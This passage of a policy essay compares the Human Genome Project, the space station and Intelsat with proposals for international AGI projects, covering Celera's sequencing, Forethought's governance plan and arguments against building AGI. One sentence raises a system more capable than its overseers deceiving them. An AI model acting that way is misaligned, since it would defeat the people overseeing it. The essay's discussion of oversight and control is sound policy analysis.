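If a laboratory reads N fragments, each L bases long, from random places in a genome of G bases, the chance that any one read misses a particular base is 1 − L/G. The chance that all N reads miss it is (1 − L/G)^N, which is very close to e^(−c), where c = NL/G is the coverage, the average number of times the laboratory reads each base. Venter and colleagues report 27,271,853 reads with an average length of 543 bases. That gives a coverage of 5.11 for a genome of 2.9 billion bases. The public data added 2.96.

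| Data | Average coverage (c) | Chance of missing a base | Expected missed bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera's reads alone | 5.11 | 0.60% | 17.5 million |
| Celera's reads and public data | 8.07 | 0.03% | 0.9 million |

The public data reduced the expected number of missed bases about nineteenfold. Celera would have had to do 58 percent more sequencing to get the same coverage without it. The company had planned to read the genome ten times but cut this to about five, partly because it could use the public data.

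The public data was not spread at random, although the formula assumes it was. Celera's scientists estimated that the public database lacked about 240 million bases of their sequence. They had cut the public sequence into pieces that covered each of its bases twice, so only those 240 million bases depended on Celera's reads alone. With a 0.60 percent chance of missing each one, Celera would have missed about 1.4 million of them, which is not far from the simpler estimate.

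Missed bases were also a small part of the problem. The assembly Celera used for its analysis still had gaps totalling about 250 million bases, many of them where the software could not assemble repeated sequences. More coverage alone would not have closed those gaps.

### Whether Celera's sequence was independent

Venter and colleagues described their work as a true assembly from scratch. They cut the public sequence into 550-base pieces and discarded the information about how the public project had arranged them. They said this also kept them from copying the public project's errors, since they had found signs that about 2 percent of its stretches were wrongly assembled. The long-range order of the assembly came largely from Celera's own paired reads.

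Waterston, Sulston and Eric Lander, who led one of the large American centres, disputed this in 2002. They argued that Celera had cut the public sequence into evenly overlapping pieces that a computer could easily put back together, so the pieces still contained much of the public project's work. Celera had made two assemblies. For the one it chose for its analysis, it had first sorted the data into regions of the genome, partly using public maps.

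*Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) describes another assembly that Celera made in 2001 from its own 27 million reads, and compares it with the nearly complete public sequence. This comparison can show how well the shotgun method works without public sequence, but the critics were still right that the version published in *Science* was not independent, since Celera had used public data throughout. They were less convincing if they meant that the method could not work, because researchers later used it to sequence many other large genomes.

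### Whether openness led to more research

Celera sequenced some genes before the public project did. Its restrictions on those genes lasted only until the public project had sequenced them too, by 2003. In a 2013 study, the economist Heidi Williams used these temporary restrictions to test whether limiting access to a gene discouraged later work on it.

Williams identified 1,682 genes that had been under Celera's terms and compared them with genes that the public project had sequenced over the same period. She counted scientific papers linking each gene to a human trait or disease, and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. By 2009 the Celera genes had attracted about 20 to 30 percent less research and product development, even though Celera's restrictions had lasted two years at most. To test whether scientists had simply found those genes less interesting,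 she also followed individual genes over time, and found that work on them increased after the restrictions ended.

Maxson Jones and colleagues take Williams's results as evidence that daily sharing was better for innovation than Celera's approach. But Williams compared free access with Celera's terms, so her study cannot show whether releasing data within a day worked any better than releasing it within a month, a point Olson and Venter had disputed in 1996.

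Patents seem to have mattered less. In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful American patent applications with genes in applications that failed. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others, so whether a gene gets a patent depends partly on luck. On average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or product development. One likely reason for the difference is that patents are public, so any scientist could read the sequences in them, whereas many of Celera's users had to pay to see the data.

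## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The genome project's centres knew they had to produce about three billion bases of sequence, to an accuracy they had agreed in advance. They also had a method that would work if they bought enough machines. The space station's engineers had harder problems, but the Soviet Union and the United States had both flown stations before. AI developers have no comparable definition of when their work is finished, and they disagree about which methods to use.

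### Whether money can buy progress

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas ask when a state could reach AGI quickly by spending heavily, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. They think this depends on the problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can split it into parts and work on them at the same time. They argue that if the US government had spent 40 percent of national income on nuclear weapons in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into smaller ones, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and money could speed up work on each.

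Sequencing could be divided among many centres, each taking its own stretch of DNA. Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that work on AGI probably could not be divided as widely, and that it still needed basic discoveries. But they allowed that developers might already have the right methods and need only far more data and computing power.

They also suggested watching for an AI laboratory that suddenly sought and attracted vastly more money, because it had probably found a way to use it. At that time no laboratory had billions of dollars in annual funding, and OpenAI had spent an estimated $12 million on the computing to train GPT-3, then its most striking language model. AI companies now spend many times more, and their systems have improved enormously. Investors can misjudge, and the improvement came from better training methods as well as scale. Still, it is much harder than it was in 2020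 to argue that a large project to build AI would have no clear way to spend its money.

The objection remains strong for projects to make AI safe. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed one, and named the ISS and the HGP among its inspirations. One reason it gave was that nobody knows how to align an AI with social values, or make it reliably act on them. According to Levin and Maas, a huge project might fail because of this same kind of ignorance. Kaushik and Korda raised the same problem in a critique that the Institute for Law & AI summarises. They argue that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, while alignment researchers disagree about both their goal and how to reach it.

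A safety project could respond by funding many of those ideas at once. Levin and Maas see having several approaches to try in parallel as a sign that money will help. Some safety work also has fairly clear targets, such as protecting model weights from theft or testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

The results of joint AI development would be harder to check than those of the Human Genome Project. A sequencing centre could read a stretch of DNA again and count the mistakes. AI developers can find out within hours whether a new model writes better code, but nobody has an equally direct test of whether a system more capable than its overseers will stay honest when it could deceive them.

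### Starting behind the companies

The genome project was also cheap by the standards of today's AI industry. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The other figures below are from Levin and Maas and date from 2020.

| Project | Approximate spending per year |
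|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | $400 million |
| Large Hadron Collider at CERN, construction | $475 million |
| ITER, construction | just under $2 billion |
| International Space Station | $11–15 billion |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo programme at its peak, as a share of the 2020 US economy | $80 billion |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | up to $740 billion |

The companies' total includes spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and they expect to earn money from the equipment they buy. Even so, at this rate they spend the equivalent of the genome project's thirteen-year budget about every three days. Levin and Maas assumed that an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be effectively beyond the private sector's means, but companies can now afford one.

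*An AI for humanity* (Goodson, 2023) nevertheless calls for an international public project, modelled on the HGP, to build open models better than the commercial ones. Goodson compares OpenAI to Celera because both companies promised openness at first and later became more closed. That comparison is fair, but he is wrong that the HGP resolved to sequence the genome and release the data daily to stop Celera. The project was already well under way when Celera's founders announced their plans, and its centres had agreed on rapid release two years earlier. A public AI project, by contrast, would start behind the companies, without their staff, computers or income.

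Governments could get round this by hiring the companies. Under Forethought's plan, an international project would contract AI development out to one or more leading developers and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and it concedes that governments might struggle to put that much into a single project.

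A public model for schools or neglected languages would not have to be the best in the world, and reproducing last year's model usually costs much less than developing a new one. Goodson pointed to Falcon, an open model from a state-funded institute in the United Arab Emirates, as evidence that a single well-funded laboratory could come close to the leaders. Companies publish open models too, but they can change their policies. Meta released its first Llama model under a restrictive licence and loosened the terms after people complained.

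Staffing would be a problem for a safety project as well. Most of the genome project's scientists already worked in universities and public institutes, but many AI safety researchers work for the companies whose systems they are trying to make safe. This is why Ho and colleagues worry that a joint project would draw them away from those companies.

### Publishing a sequence and publishing a model

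The DNA sequence that the HGP released describes something already present in every human cell, and a company that wanted to use it to make a drug still had years of work to do. Published model weights are much closer to a finished product. Anyone with suitable computers can run the model or train it further to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. If the model could help someone attack a power grid, a Bermuda-style rule of immediate release would give that help to everyone. Even a closed project carries some of this risk, because its researchers may be able to copy the models they study.

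There is still a good case for open models. Goodson argues that AI companies took human knowledge without permission and now charge people for access to it. He adds that if one or two companies end up with most of the profits, other governments will have little to redistribute to people who lose their jobs. Outside scientists can also study an open model in ways its developer might not, and a country that runs its own copy does not depend on a foreign company's goodwill. Goodson is less convincing on danger. He dismisses talk of existential risk as a "smokescreen" from large technology companies, but criminals can still find uses for a model that does not threaten human survival.

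Secrecy also has drawbacks, as the history of nuclear weapons shows. Around the start of the Second World War, physicists outside the Soviet Union began withholding papers on nuclear fission. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed the gap in the journals and took it as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility. After the war, American secrecy rules obstructed legitimate research and strained relations with Britain. The Soviet Union still built a bomb within a few years, partly with the help of wartime spies. The example suggests that a closed AI project should expect to lose some of its secrets, although publishing the bomb designs would not have been safer.

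A joint project could publish its safety methods and test results while keeping its weights closed. That would save laboratories from repeating each other's work, as the Bermuda rules were meant to do. Some safety methods could still be risky to publish, because a technique that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful to an attacker.

### Whether partners would need each other

Russia and the United States kept the station going through the war in Ukraine partly because neither could fly its half alone. A partner in an AI project could leave with a copy of the model's weights and lose very little.

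Forethought tries to create dependence artificially. Its project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The main purpose is to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI.

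These measures might work against a sudden seizure, but they are weaker than the station's physical ties. A data centre has to decrypt the weights, at least inside its chips, to run the model, so engineers in the host country might find a way to extract them. Shutdown switches do not erase what the researchers have learned, and a government with enough chips of its own could hire them to train a new model. A switch that any founder can use also lets one government halt the project during an unrelated quarrel.

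Chips might create a stronger tie. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the United States cannot currently replace TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. This gives allies bargaining power. But chips keep working for years after delivery, while the station needs power and steering every day, so a country that had stockpiled enough chips could leave. The dependence would also mostly bind the United States to its allies. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which gives China a reason to build its own industry.

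### Keeping everyone else out

Celera competed with the genome project, and China built its own space station. Both public projects still reached their goals, because a second genome sequence or station does not make the first one dangerous. Some AGI proposals would not work if a rival existed. MAGIC depends on a worldwide ban on other advanced AI training, and members of Forethought's proposed project would agree to stop frontier training outside it, so that its developers had time to slow down or pause.

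Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks reject an American Manhattan Project for AGI because they think it assumes that rivals will not resist (Fortune, 2025). A project run by the United States and its allies would have much the same problem with China.

Under Forethought's proposal, other countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and shares in the project. The project would set aside 10 percent of its equity for these countries, dividing half equally and half by population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, China would get about 1 percent, compared with 52 percent for the United States. China could buy more shares by joining as an ordinary member, but it could never get the founders' role in major decisions.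 A government that believed AGI was close seems unlikely to give up its own programme on these terms.

Levin and Maas expect cooperation to become harder as AGI comes within reach. While nobody knows how to build it, a state gives up little by promising not to race. Once there is a clear route, each government can reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side", and start early to avoid coming second. Both might prefer that neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. The space station's main partners never faced this choice because the space race between them had already ended.

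### Intelsat and open investment

Forethought suggests Intelsat as a better precedent than a scientific laboratory because AGI would be a commercial product. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Members put in capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. Their companies won contracts in proportion to each member's investment only if their price and quality were competitive, a rule that would have prevented some of ITER's problems.

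Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the network. The United States began with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

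Negotiators finished the first agreements within two years of the American law that started the process, and the satellites covered the globe by 1969. They moved quickly by leaving out the United Nations and postponing the hardest questions. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management of the network away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it.

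Forethought proposes the same approach for AGI, with a temporary treaty replaced by permanent terms by 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever comes first. This part of the plan is weak because a country that already controlled most of an AGI project might be far more powerful by the time it had to renegotiate, and would have less reason to give anything up. The United States, by contrast, accepted a smaller role in Intelsat partly because it expected its technical lead to shrink.

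Unlike the station and the genome project, Intelsat also kept a near-monopoly in its field, international satellite communications, for more than a decade. But it faced weak competition. The Soviet Union was behind in the technology and had little need for an international network, and its own system, Intersputnik, stayed small. China is a much stronger competitor in AI. Forethought also accepts that AGI would matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which makes governments less willing to share it.

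The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a more modest alternative, open global investment. Companies would keep developing AGI under their home government's regulations but sell shares widely abroad, including to rival governments. In one version, a single country could own up to 20 percent. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell, and the companies might spread their data centres across several countries to make seizure harder.

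This arrangement would need no joint laboratory or new treaty, and it is close to what already happens. People in poor countries would own very little, though Bostrom argues that a purely American government project would leave out almost 96 percent of the world's population altogether. He also concedes that rivals would probably continue their own programmes, though perhaps with less urgency. The arrangement depends on the host government keeping its promise, and the pressure to break it would be greatest when AGI looked close and the shares were most valuable.

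### Whether to build it together at all

All these plans assume that somebody should build AGI. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should yet. They say that nobody knows how to safely build AI smarter than humans, and that bringing researchers together won't change that, just as a team of alchemists could not turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist could. A joint project would also need a ban everywhere else to give it time. If states could enforce such a ban, Yudkowsky and Soares see no good reason to add a laboratory that might build the dangerous system itself.

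They also doubt that the laboratory's managers would keep saying no. Researchers would go on promising cures and wealth, perhaps for decades, and managers tend to think their job is to approve research. They cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 when NASA launched it after several postponements. They admit they know less about institutions than about AI, and one accident is too little evidence to predict how an international body would behave. But the worry applies directly to a plan like MAGIC, whose researchers are supposed to stop whenever a safety proof fails.

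The claim that nobody can do this safely is more disputed, and many AI researchers think safety methods will improve as the systems do. States can cooperate on some things without settling that argument. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compared areas of safety research by how far cooperation might spread dangerous abilities or sensitive information. They consider two areas suitable even for rivals: shared protocols for safety work, and verification, the methods by which states could check that others are keeping an agreement. Neither requires a jointly owned frontier model. Verification would also help people who want a ban, since a ban needs some way to detect violations.

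### What governments have started

As of late 2026, no government is known to have begun a joint international project to build frontier AI. The European Union has come closest in how it describes its plans. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres and compared the plan to a CERN for AI. But these centres would supply computing power to many companies and researchers for their own models. Several governments' AI safety institutes formed a network in 2024 and have tested models together, but China did not join the network.

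Chatham House describes a larger project, an international research coalition inspired by CERN, as an increasingly prominent proposal among academics and policymakers. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage supports the idea but says the biggest obstacle is that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. Forethought's January 2026 plan includes a draft treaty with voting shares and a list of members, but its author calls it work in progress and does not expect to take it further.
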